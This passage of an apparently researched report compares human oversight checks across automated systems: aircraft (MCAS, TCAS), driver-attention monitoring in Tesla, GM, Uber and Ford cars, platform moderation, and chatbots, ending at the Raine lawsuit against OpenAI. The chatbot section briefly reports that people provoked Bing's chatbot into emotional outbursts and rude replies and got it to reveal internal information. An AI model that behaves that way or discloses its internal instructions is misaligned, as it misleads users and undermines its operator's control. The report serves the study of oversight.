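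Boeing also had a contrary result of its own. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation and found the condition "catastrophic", according to CBS News's account of *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing recorded the result in six internal reports over several years but did not tell the FAA or its customers. One slow response doesn't establish how long pilots usually take, but it was a good reason to run more tests, particularly as a test pilot should be better prepared than an airline crew.

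The FAA was poorly placed to notice the problem. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on its behalf, and an FAA office of 45 people oversaw their organisation of about 1,500. Boeing spread its description of MCAS over several documents and did not update some of them when it extended the function to lower speeds. The international panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Its chairman, Christopher Hart, pointed out that certification had helped produce a very good safety record, with about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. The process generally worked well but was weak where a design depended on an untested assumption about people.

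### The redesign of MCAS

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. Its order setting the conditions, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), required new flight control software. The software compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and, if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle becomes too high. It must also stop while the pilot can still control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone.

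The sensor comparison, the single activation and the cap on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser are technical limits, though the purpose of the cap is to preserve the pilot's override. Other changes help pilots directly. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures. An alert for disagreeing sensors also became standard, having previously worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Pilots also had to train for the MAX in a full flight simulator.

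The FAA now required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. This nearly reversed its approach of November 2018, when the FAA had relied mainly on such a procedure for protection.

Some commenters on the order, including families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, objected to the basic design of MCAS, and several wanted Boeing to remove it. The FAA replied that the aircraft could fly and land safely without MCAS, so the function could switch itself off after a fault. This is a reasonable answer to the danger in the crashes, where MCAS did harm by activating when it shouldn't have.

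Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, conclude that Airbus's and Boeing's design philosophies for cockpit automation each carry their own risks. The two manufacturers' accidents do not show that either approach is safer. The paper recommends that manufacturers explain any departure from an established philosophy to existing users, which Boeing failed to do for 737 pilots.

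### Überlingen, 2002

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control. Equipment on nearby aircraft exchanges radio signals, and if two aircraft are about to collide, TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots then fly the manoeuvre.

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at the same altitude above Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions and repeated his own. The DHL crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing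 all 71 people on board.

The German accident investigators reported in 2004 that the international rules on TCAS had been incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. Two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided in January 2001, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. The last-second dive injured about 100 people.

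In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, changed its procedures to require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A later version of the software was better at reversing its advice when one crew wasn't following it.

The new rule removed the controller's discretion and most of the pilots'. The case for it is strong because TCAS coordinates its advice between the two aircraft, while a controller works from radar that updates more slowly and must speak to each crew in turn. It is also safer for both crews to follow the same source than for each to choose between two. More human authority would not have solved this problem, since the Tupolev's crew was already free to choose between the instructions and chose the wrong one.

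### How the aircraft cases sort

The A300 falls between "added after a near miss" and "added after harm". Airbus offered the override after three near misses, but the modification was optional, and China Airlines installed it only after the Nagoya crash. "Added after harm" therefore better describes when the override reached the aircraft that needed it. The modification counts as a human decision because it lets a pilot take over by pushing on the controls.

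At release, the 737 MAX already had trim and cut-out switches that let pilots stop MCAS, however hard they were to use in time. The later fix combined technical limits with better training and alerts.

Pilots could always decide whether to follow TCAS advice. The 2003 rule added no human decision, but a person still flies the manoeuvre, so the rule doesn't fit neatly into either kind of repair. The entry is "technical limit" because of the software change.

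| System | Timing of the check | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A300 autopilot | Added after harm | Human decision |
| Boeing 737 MAX (MCAS) | In place at release | Both |
| TCAS | In place at release | Technical limit, with less human discretion |

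## Cars: checking that the driver is watching

A partly automated car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, while the driver watches the road and takes over when it makes a mistake. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2 on a scale drawn up by the standards body SAE International. Three of the 20 systems drive cars. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise are partial automation systems sold to the public. The third, Uber's self-driving system, was being tested with a paid employee at the wheel.

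Taking over is much easier in a car than in the aircraft described earlier, because a driver can brake or turn the wheel at any moment. But the driver has to notice the danger first, and a car that drives itself well for hours gives them little reason to keep watching. Carmakers therefore rely on monitoring the driver's attention.

### Hands and eyes

The older method uses a sensor in the steering column that measures torque, the turning force of the driver's hands. If the sensor detects none for a set time, the car shows a warning, then sounds an alarm, and may then slow down and stop. The method is cheap, but it does not detect where the driver is looking. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, or hang a weight on the wheel to imitate a hand. A careful driver with a light grip may also get needless warnings.

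The newer method uses a camera, usually on the steering column or above the mirror, to follow the driver's head and eyes. This gives much better evidence of where the driver is looking, but not of what they are thinking about. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the US car safety regulator, told Fortune (2024) that a driver can have eyes on the road and still be "a million miles away in your head". A camera may also miss drunkenness or drowsiness. Ford's, for example, is used only to detect distraction.

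### Tesla Autopilot, 2016 to 2023

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015 with torque monitoring. On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was using it on a highway near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned across his path. Neither he nor the car braked, and he died. This was the first known US death involving Autopilot, although a fatal crash in China that January may also have involved it.

According to the Fortune (2017) account of the investigation, Brown and the truck driver had at least ten seconds to react to each other. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, during which the sensor detected Brown's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The car warned him seven times, and he always responded before Autopilot would have shut itself off. At one point, about six minutes passed between warnings without any detectable force on the wheel. Two minutes before the crash he raised his cruising speed,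 which reset the timer for the next warning without requiring him to look at the road.

Two federal agencies investigated. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety and can order a recall. The NTSB, which investigates road crashes as well as aircraft accidents, can only make recommendations.

NHTSA finished first, in January 2017, and found no defect. Autopilot had worked as designed, and the design required the driver's full attention. EHS Today reported that by then Tesla had shortened the time before a hands-off warning and made the timing depend partly on the type of road. Tesla had also added a "strike out" feature, which disabled Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver kept ignoring warnings.

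In September 2017, the NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too heavily on the automation, but it also criticised Autopilot's design. Ensar Becic, one of its investigators, called steering torque "a poor surrogate for monitoring driving engagement" (Los Angeles Times, 2017). The board asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to find a better way of checking attention and to stop drivers from using partial automation on roads it wasn't designed for.

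Tesla kept the torque sensor as its only check for almost four more years. In 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company had rejected eye tracking because it was ineffective, and denied that cost was the reason. A driver who died using Autopilot in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 had been playing a game on his phone. Another died a year later in Delray Beach, Florida, when his Tesla, also on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing its path, much as Brown's had. In May 2021 Tesla began to monitor drivers with the cabin camera that its Model 3 and Model Y cars already carried. Many older Teslas had no such camera.

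NHTSA opened a second investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. The next year it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. The agency met Tesla to discuss its concerns on October 16, 2023, according to its letter to the company, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). On December 12, Tesla filed for a recall of about two million cars, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla acknowledged that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

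The recall came seven years and seven months after Brown's death, and more than six years after the NTSB's recommendations. NHTSA and Tesla reached agreement eight weeks after NHTSA raised its concerns with the company. Most of the delay was the gap of more than four and a half years between the end of NHTSA's first investigation and the start of its second.

NHTSA closed the second investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. It concluded that the controls and warnings had, in certain circumstances, been inadequate for a system that needs constant supervision. This nearly reversed its 2017 finding, although the basic design had changed little. NHTSA had treated the driver's full attention as a condition of using Autopilot in 2017, but by 2024 it was examining whether Autopilot did enough to keep that attention.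 The later approach is the better test of a product that ordinary people use every day.

### Did the recall work?

Tesla sent most of its recall remedy over the internet, without the trip to the dealer that recalls used to require. The software update added more prominent warnings, extra checks when a driver switched on Autopilot's steering, and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had received it. Airbus had far less success with the optional autopilot modification that China Airlines put off before the Nagoya crash. But Tesla's figure measures only delivery, and drivers may watch the road no more than they did before.

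On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened a "recall query" to check whether the remedy was adequate. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that the agency also knew of at least 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. When NHTSA staff tested the update with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference in when the warnings began.

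Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that the remedy failed, since some crashes would happen even with a good remedy, and there was no crash rate from before the update to compare them with. The camera test is more worrying because it suggests that a driver whose camera was blocked would be warned no sooner than before the recall. Owners of older cars without a camera may not get much earlier warnings either, though they did get the other changes.

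NHTSA appears to have published no conclusion to this inquiry by late 2026. It has since also investigated Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still requires a supervising driver. In March 2026 it upgraded an investigation covering about 3.2 million cars with the system to an engineering analysis, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

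### Why Super Cruise had a camera from the start

General Motors began selling Super Cruise in autumn 2017, on the Cadillac CT6. An infrared camera on the steering column tracked the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looked away for too long, a light bar on the steering wheel flashed, and further warnings followed. If the driver still didn't respond, Super Cruise disengaged and the car slowed to a stop with its hazard lights on. Super Cruise also worked only on divided highways that GM had mapped, whereas Brown had been able to use Autopilot on a road where trucks could cross.

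GM announced Super Cruise in 2012 and was probably committed to most of the design by 2016, when Brown died. It may still have learned from his death, since it launched the system more than a year later.

A better explanation is that GM wanted drivers to be able to take their hands off the wheel. A torque sensor can't monitor drivers who do that, so GM needed another way to check on them. Ford's BlueCruise follows the same logic. It uses both torque and a camera in the mode that requires drivers to hold the wheel, but only the camera in hands-free mode. Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so it could treat torque as good enough.

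How the companies released their products also mattered. Tesla switched Autopilot on through a software update to cars people already owned, which had no camera facing the driver. GM put Super Cruise on a new version of one expensive model, where it could add whatever equipment the feature needed.

This evidence doesn't show that Super Cruise has saved more lives. GM sold it on far fewer cars at first and confined it to safer roads, so it would be hard to isolate the camera's effect by comparing deaths.

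### Uber in Tempe: from two people to one

Uber's test cars were meant to drive themselves, but the software was unfinished, so an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. A second employee rode along until late 2017, when Uber cut the crew to one. Uber maintained that the second person had been there to record data, not for safety.

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a single operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it had to predict her path afresh. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking to keep it from interfering with the test software. Vasquez was looking at her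 phone and looked up about a second before the car hit and killed Herzberg.

The NTSB's 2019 investigation named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber's supervision of its operators. The car had a camera facing the driver's seat, and managers could have used the recordings to catch operators looking at their phones, but they rarely checked. The board thought removing the second operator had made the poor supervision worse.

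Uber's argument that the second person was only there for data isn't very persuasive, because a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed Vasquez's phone, or at least made her less likely to use it. When Uber resumed self-driving tests on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, monitored operators' attention in real time, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

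### Ford BlueCruise and the limits of a camera

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show how a driver can unintentionally fool a driver-monitoring camera. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph in the dark. One person died in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. The cars were using BlueCruise, which Ford launched in 2021 and which is not one of the 20 systems. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs what the cameras recorded.

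Ford's system gave its first warning after a driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen for four seconds in total, in three glances of 1.0 to 1.6 seconds. After each one he looked at the road for 0.4 seconds or less, which restarted the countdown. Eight years earlier, Brown's change of speed had restarted Autopilot's timer in the same way.

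The Philadelphia driver, who was impaired by alcohol, seemed to be looking straight ahead but was probably looking at a phone propped at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person take the same position and look at a phone there, the system recorded that he was looking through the windshield.

Both weaknesses have known remedies. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, gives its top rating only to cars that can detect phone use and repeated short glances. Under its rules, a driver who looks away for a total of ten seconds in any 30-second period should get a warning, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash.

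A stricter system would therefore have warned him more often, but it might not have saved the other driver, because warnings can't make a driver keep watching the road. BlueCruise had already warned him twice in the last half minute, the second time eight seconds before the crash, and he went back to the screen.

The driver's attention was crucial because the car had few other safeguards. Above 65 mph, its cruise control was designed not to slow for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford chose this design because false alarms could make the car brake suddenly in traffic. The emergency braking system was also unlikely to detect a stopped car at that speed in the dark. Ford told drivers in the manual to watch the road at all times, but didn't specifically mention the 65 mph limit.

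Ford was also slow to find out about the crashes. It learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators called. Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes involving partial automation, but a carmaker can only report those it knows about. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the reports, largely because its cars send crash data to the company automatically. Its competitors' much lower numbers are therefore weak evidence that their systems are safer. A regulator that doesn't hear about crashes will also be slow to seek a recall.

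In March 2026 the NTSB asked Ford to correct the camera system's weaknesses in new cars. Ford promised "serious consideration", Shepardson reported for Reuters, and NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise open at the time. Drivers have continued to use BlueCruise heavily, and in autumn 2026 their total passed one billion hands-free miles, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*.

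### A rule in Europe but not in the United States

In 2020, the NTSB first asked NHTSA to require effective attention monitoring. NHTSA was to develop a performance standard with SAE International and then make it compulsory for new cars with partial automation. SAE showed little interest, and NHTSA continued its research alone. It presented some initial results in November 2025.

There was still no federal standard for attention monitoring when NTSB investigators reported on the Ford crashes in March 2026, almost ten years after Brown's death. The board replaced its earlier request with a more specific one, for systems that count repeated short glances and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and extended the rule to all new cars in July 2026. Its rule also covers manual driving.

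The United States has moved faster to address the technical limit. A new federal standard for automatic emergency braking covers situations like the two Ford crashes, in which a car travelling at highway speed in the dark hit a stationary one. Automatic braking may protect people better than another warning would, because it still works when the driver isn't paying attention.

### Sorting the three cars

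Autopilot fits best under "added after harm", though it is a close call, because someone who counts its original torque sensor as attention monitoring would choose "in place at release". The failure in Williston was that Brown wasn't watching the road, which a torque sensor can't detect. A camera that could detect this arrived in 2021, after several deaths. The repair was of both kinds, since the new warnings are meant to keep the driver supervising, while the suspension takes Autopilot away without anyone's approval.

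Super Cruise checked that the driver was watching when GM first sold it, and there is no later repair to classify. Uber had a second person in the car but removed that person before the crash. Afterwards it put a second person back and restored Volvo's automatic braking, so its repair also counts as both human and technical.

| System | Timing of the check | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Added after harm | Both |
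| GM Super Cruise | In place at release | None |
| Uber test cars | Restored or strengthened after harm | Both |

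## Content moderation: human review and appeal

A large platform receives far more posts than its staff could read, so software checks almost everything and people look at a small share. Human oversight here means that a person reviews a post before the platform removes it, or afterwards if the author appeals. Three of the 20 systems belong in this section: Facebook's tool for choosing who sees an advertisement, the nudity filter Facebook used on Instagram, and YouTube's system for removing videos.

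### From score to appeal

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. It gives each post a score, here between 0 and 1, and the platform sets two thresholds. Software immediately removes posts that score above the higher threshold and queues those between the two for a human reviewer. It takes no action on posts below the lower threshold unless a user reports them.

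Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a published reply from Facebook's parent company, describes both routes and adds that Facebook typically allows automatic removal only when the software is at least as accurate as its reviewers. That condition is sensible, but a classifier can be accurate overall and still do badly on a rare kind of post.

An invented example shows what the thresholds do. A photo site receives a million posts a day, which its classifier scores as follows:

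- 0.95 or more: 10,000 posts, of which 200 are harmless.
- 0.75 to 0.95: 15,000 posts, of which 2,000 are harmless.
- 0.5 to 0.75: 15,000 posts, of which 6,000 are harmless.
- Below 0.5: all the rest, of which 4,000 break the rules.

The site removes posts with a score of 0.95 or higher and sends those between 0.5 and 0.95 to 60 reviewers. Each reviewer reads 500 posts a day and, for simplicity, is assumed to make no mistakes. If half of the reviewers fall ill, the site can either lower the removal threshold to 0.75, so that software removes posts that people used to review, or raise the review threshold to 0.75, so that nobody reviews posts between 0.5 and 0.75.

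| Setting | Harmless posts removed | Posts for reviewers | Reviewers needed | Violations left online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 200 | 30,000 | 60 | 4,000 |
| Lower removal threshold | 2,200 | 15,000 | 30 | 4,000 |
| Higher review threshold | 200 | 15,000 | 30 | 13,000 |

Either change halves the work, but one multiplies wrongful removals by eleven and the other more than triples the violations that stay up. The site would need a better classifier or more people to avoid both increases.

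An appeal can correct a wrongful removal only if the author files one. If one in ten of the 2,200 authors appeals, the reviewers restore 220 posts and the other 1,980 stay down. On YouTube, an appeal goes to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision. Google's *Transparency Report* lists about 9.1 million removed videos for one quarter, 369,398 appeals and 46,372 reinstatements. Creators appealed about 4% of removals and won about one appeal in eight. Some of the other 96% of removals may also have been wrong, since some people don't think an appeal is worth the trouble.

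### Facebook's advertising categories, 2017

Facebook let advertisers pick their audience from a list of categories, and its software added to the list automatically. Something people typed into their profile as an employer or a field of study could become a category that advertisers could target.

In September 2017, reporters at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica followed up a tip and found the category "Jew hater", with 2,274 people in it, in Facebook's advertising system. ProPublica's *Facebook enabled advertisers to reach Jew haters* recounts that this was too few people for an advertisement, and that the system suggested adding those interested in the "Second Amendment". The reporters instead added more antisemitic and Nazi categories, then people interested in a German far-right party. They paid $30 for three advertisements, which carried ordinary ProPublica articles and posts. Facebook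 approved all three within 15 minutes, and its approval screen listed "Jew hater" under the Polish word for antisemitism.

Facebook deleted the categories when ProPublica asked about them. The magazine Slate then found others, including "Ku-Klux-Klan", and Facebook withdrew every category based on what people had typed into the education and employment fields. *Self-Reported Targeting* (Dunn, 2017), a notice to developers, puts the total at more than three million terms. Facebook's staff reviewed the most common terms by hand and restored about 5,000, such as "nurse" and "student". From then on, people were to review new options before advertisers could see them.

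With this confirmation step, Facebook restored fewer than one in 500 of the terms its software had generated. Most of the others were probably harmless, but checking millions of rarely used terms would have cost more than they were worth to advertisers. Facebook had been able to offer so many only because nobody reviewed them.

Facebook had some warning, because a year earlier ProPublica had bought a housing advertisement that excluded African Americans. Facebook responded with a system meant to stop such advertisements, but it seems not to have looked for other problems with the categories. Fox Business' *Facebook Looks to Curtail Ads Targeting Users Interested in Anti-Semitic Topics* reported that Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, admitted the company had neither anticipated the antisemitic categories nor found them itself.

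The new review did not catch everything. In 2019 the Los Angeles Times found that advertisers could still target users whom Facebook had classed as interested in Nazis. According to Futurism's summary of the story, Facebook had said since 2017 that employees reviewed every category. A spokesman conceded that the company should have caught most of these options sooner.

### A breast cancer post on Instagram, 2020

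In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture for Pink October, an annual breast cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them showing uncovered nipples. A classifier removed the post, even though Facebook's rules, which also applied on Instagram, expressly allowed uncovered nipples for breast cancer awareness.

The user appealed to Facebook. It is unclear whether a person reviewed the appeal, because the pandemic had left Facebook short of reviewers and the company had said that they would not look at every appeal. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, a body Facebook created to judge its moderation decisions. The Board can overrule the company on a particular post, but its wider recommendations are not binding.

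Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board had chosen the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board disagreed and overturned the removal on January 28, 2021. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* points out that the post had been missing for the whole of the campaign it was made for. It attributes the error to a lack of proper human oversight and asks Facebook, among other things, to:

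- let users appeal to a person when software removes a post for nudity;
- tell users when the decision was automated;
- audit a representative sample of automated removals continuously;
- publish the number of automated removals and the share that human reviewers reverse.

The audit may be the most valuable of these because a representative sample gives an error rate and includes mistakes that users don't contest, which an appeal process misses.

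Facebook and the Board disagreed about the cause. The Board thought the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image. Facebook replied that its classifier did use text, but had processed few breast cancer posts compared with the number of prohibited nude images. It couldn't exempt posts containing those words, because people were already adding them to other images to get past the filter. If Facebook is right, the case for a human reviewer is stronger, since a person can usually tell a medical picture from one with a misleading caption.

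Facebook deployed better recognition of breast cancer text on Instagram in July 2021 and added a model for nudity in health contexts by the end of September (Meta, 2021). Over 30 days in early 2023, the improved text recognition helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that software would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. This is good evidence that the change affected the right stage of the process, though 2,500 posts a month is a small number for a platform of Instagram's size.

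Facebook changed little about how it handled appeals. In a July progress report, Facebook (2021) marked the recommendation as "implemented fully" on the grounds that reviewers already handled most appeals, but added that when reviewers were scarce, automation could help decide which appeals to close without further review. The Oversight Board lists the recommendation as declined. The Board's label is more accurate, because the Board had asked for a guarantee and Facebook kept an exception for reviewer shortages, the conditions in which the Brazilian user had appealed.

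Meta made the same kind of mistake again when it removed an animated video on breast self-examination, which had been on Facebook since 2014 with fewer than 500 views. It restored the video only when the Oversight Board asked. The Board's *Breast Self-Exam* (2024) adds that Meta said it already did the recommended audit but published nothing to demonstrate this. Without published audit results, outsiders can't tell whether the removal was a rare mistake or one of many.

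### YouTube without its reviewers, 2020

YouTube's classifiers normally flag videos for people to review. In March 2020, as the pandemic emptied its offices, YouTube announced that automated systems would start removing some videos without human review. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could have limited removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have been accurate but left more harmful videos online. It decided to remove more videos and accept more mistakes, especially in violent extremism and child safety.

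The figures for the quarter before and the first full quarter under the new arrangement come from YouTube's own reports, by way of TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020):

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
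| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

The jump in removals was probably smaller than it looks. YouTube had removed 9 million videos in the same quarter of 2019, so the increase over a year was about 27%. Removals for violent extremism, where YouTube had deliberately accepted lower accuracy, rose much more, from about 260,000 to 921,000 in one quarter.

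The success rate of appeals is better evidence that decisions got worse. It doubled, even though the share of removals that creators appealed stayed a little under 3% in both quarters. This doesn't mean that half of all removals were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

Appeals did not replace the missing reviewers either. According to YouTube, reviewers normally cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter before any action was taken against them. Appeals restored only 161,000 videos even in the worst quarter. YouTube did not remove everything its software flagged, so some of the flagged videos would have stayed up anyway, but the difference in scale suggests that many harmless videos were removed and never restored.

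YouTube softened the effects by generally not issuing strikes (penalties that can lead to a channel's removal) for videos that no person had reviewed, and by assigning extra staff to appeals. In September 2020 its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more reviewers. He said the machines were less precise than people and that hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment needed human judgement. Tubefilter asked how many reviewers had returned, but its report gives no number.

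Uber had also removed a human check, the second person in its test cars, but YouTube's decision is easier to defend because YouTube was protecting its staff in an emergency, warned creators beforehand, and published figures that showed the consequences.

### Rights to human review

Lawmakers thought of human review long before these platforms existed. France's data protection law of January 6, 1978 barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred public bodies and companies from using such a profile as the only basis for a decision. In March 1974 the newspaper Le Monde had revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link official files on citizens through a single identity number. After the outcry, the government appointed a commission, whose proposals led to the law. Because the scandal was over a plan, France's law counts as a response to a near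 miss, as this report uses the term.

The European Union took up the idea in its 1995 data protection directive, and then in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. No single accident prompted the rule. When the European Commission revised its proposal for the directive in 1992, it was worried about what is now called automation bias.

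Article 22 of the GDPR does little for most people whose posts are removed, because losing one post will rarely count as a significant effect. It also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it can miss decisions that a person formally makes but that automation bias makes automatic in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the rating.

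Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision. Under Article 20(6), they must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means, even when reviewers are scarce. But the Act does not require a person to look at a post before its removal, so human review still depends on users complaining.

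The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, after YouTube's record quarter and the removal of the Brazilian post. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Neither case can have been the main cause, since the Commission's president had promised such an act in 2019, amid long-running complaints about both illegal material online and the removal of lawful posts. A 2019 EU copyright directive had already required human review when users dispute a blocked upload.

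### Automation since 2025

The largest platforms still depend heavily on automation. In August 2025, while cutting moderation jobs in London, TikTok said its automated systems removed 85% of rule-breaking posts. Software flagged 99.5% of the roughly 894 million comments YouTube removed between July and September 2023, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The two percentages aren't comparable, because a person may still review what software has flagged.

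Meta has moved its thresholds the other way. In January 2025 it estimated that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes, and announced that its software would need much higher confidence before taking a post down. For less serious violations, it would generally wait for a user's report. In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%. One quarter is too short to prove that the new thresholds caused the rise, but the rise fits the invented example. The change did not increase the number of posts people reviewed, so it added no human oversight.

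### Where the three platforms fall

| System | Timing of the check | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook advertising categories | Added after a near miss | Human decision |
| Facebook's nudity filter | Restored or strengthened after harm | Both |
| YouTube video removal | Restored or strengthened after harm | Human decision |

The advertising case counts as a near miss because the only advertisements known to have used the categories were ProPublica's own tests. Facebook said use of the categories was not "common or widespread", which does not rule out some earlier use. Evidence of a real hate campaign would move the case to "added after harm".

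The nudity filter is harder to categorize. Human review of appeals already existed, but Facebook had cut it back during the pandemic, and the later changes sent more posts to reviewers. A reader who thinks the relevant check is human review of health posts before removal could reasonably label the case "added after harm". Facebook also improved the classifier, so the repair involved both human review and the software.

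YouTube fits its category well because it suspended much of its human review, wrongly removed many videos and then brought reviewers back. The reviewers might have returned anyway once offices were safe, but that would not change the entry.

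## Chatbots: conversation limits, alerts and review of changes

A chatbot's reply reaches the user as soon as the model produces it, whereas a social media platform can hold a post until somebody has reviewed it. An ordinary chatbot also has no natural point for a confirmation step, unlike an AI agent, which can ask before it changes a file or sends a payment.

Having a person review each reply before the user sees it would also take an enormous staff. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If each user received one reply a week and each reviewer could read 500 replies a day, OpenAI would need about 286,000 reviewers working every day. They would be reading private conversations, and users would have to wait for every answer.

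Companies therefore have to act elsewhere, and they can restrict the conversation, watch the account and alert a person when something looks wrong, or check their own changes to the chatbot before they go live. The three chatbots among the 20 systems, Microsoft's Bing, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, each illustrate one of these approaches.

### Bing's limit on turns, 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Within days, researchers and journalists had provoked it into emotional outbursts and got it to reveal internal information (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). Some users also received rude replies.

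On February 17, Microsoft limited users to five turns (one question and one reply each) per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with the earlier conversation cleared. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model". This is plausible because a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so one strange exchange can influence all the later ones.

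Microsoft also reported that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If it counted questions and replies separately, 50 messages is 25 turns, so a 25-turn cap would have affected only about 1% of conversations. Microsoft set a much lower cap, perhaps because it didn't yet know at what length the problems began.

Users asked for longer chats, and after four days Microsoft raised its strict cap to six turns per session and 60 per day. It allowed 100 per day from February 24, then ten per session and 120 per day from March 8. In a post quoted by Digital Trends (2023), Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi credited "steady progress" by the engineers. The company was already testing longer sessions, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*.

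The cap was a technical limit, since no employee looked at a conversation before it ended. It was quick to introduce and easy to loosen in stages, but it could help only with failures that build up over many turns. It also cut off harmless conversations along with hostile ones.

### ChatGPT and the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On August 26 his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death (Raine and Raine, 2025, *Complaint*).

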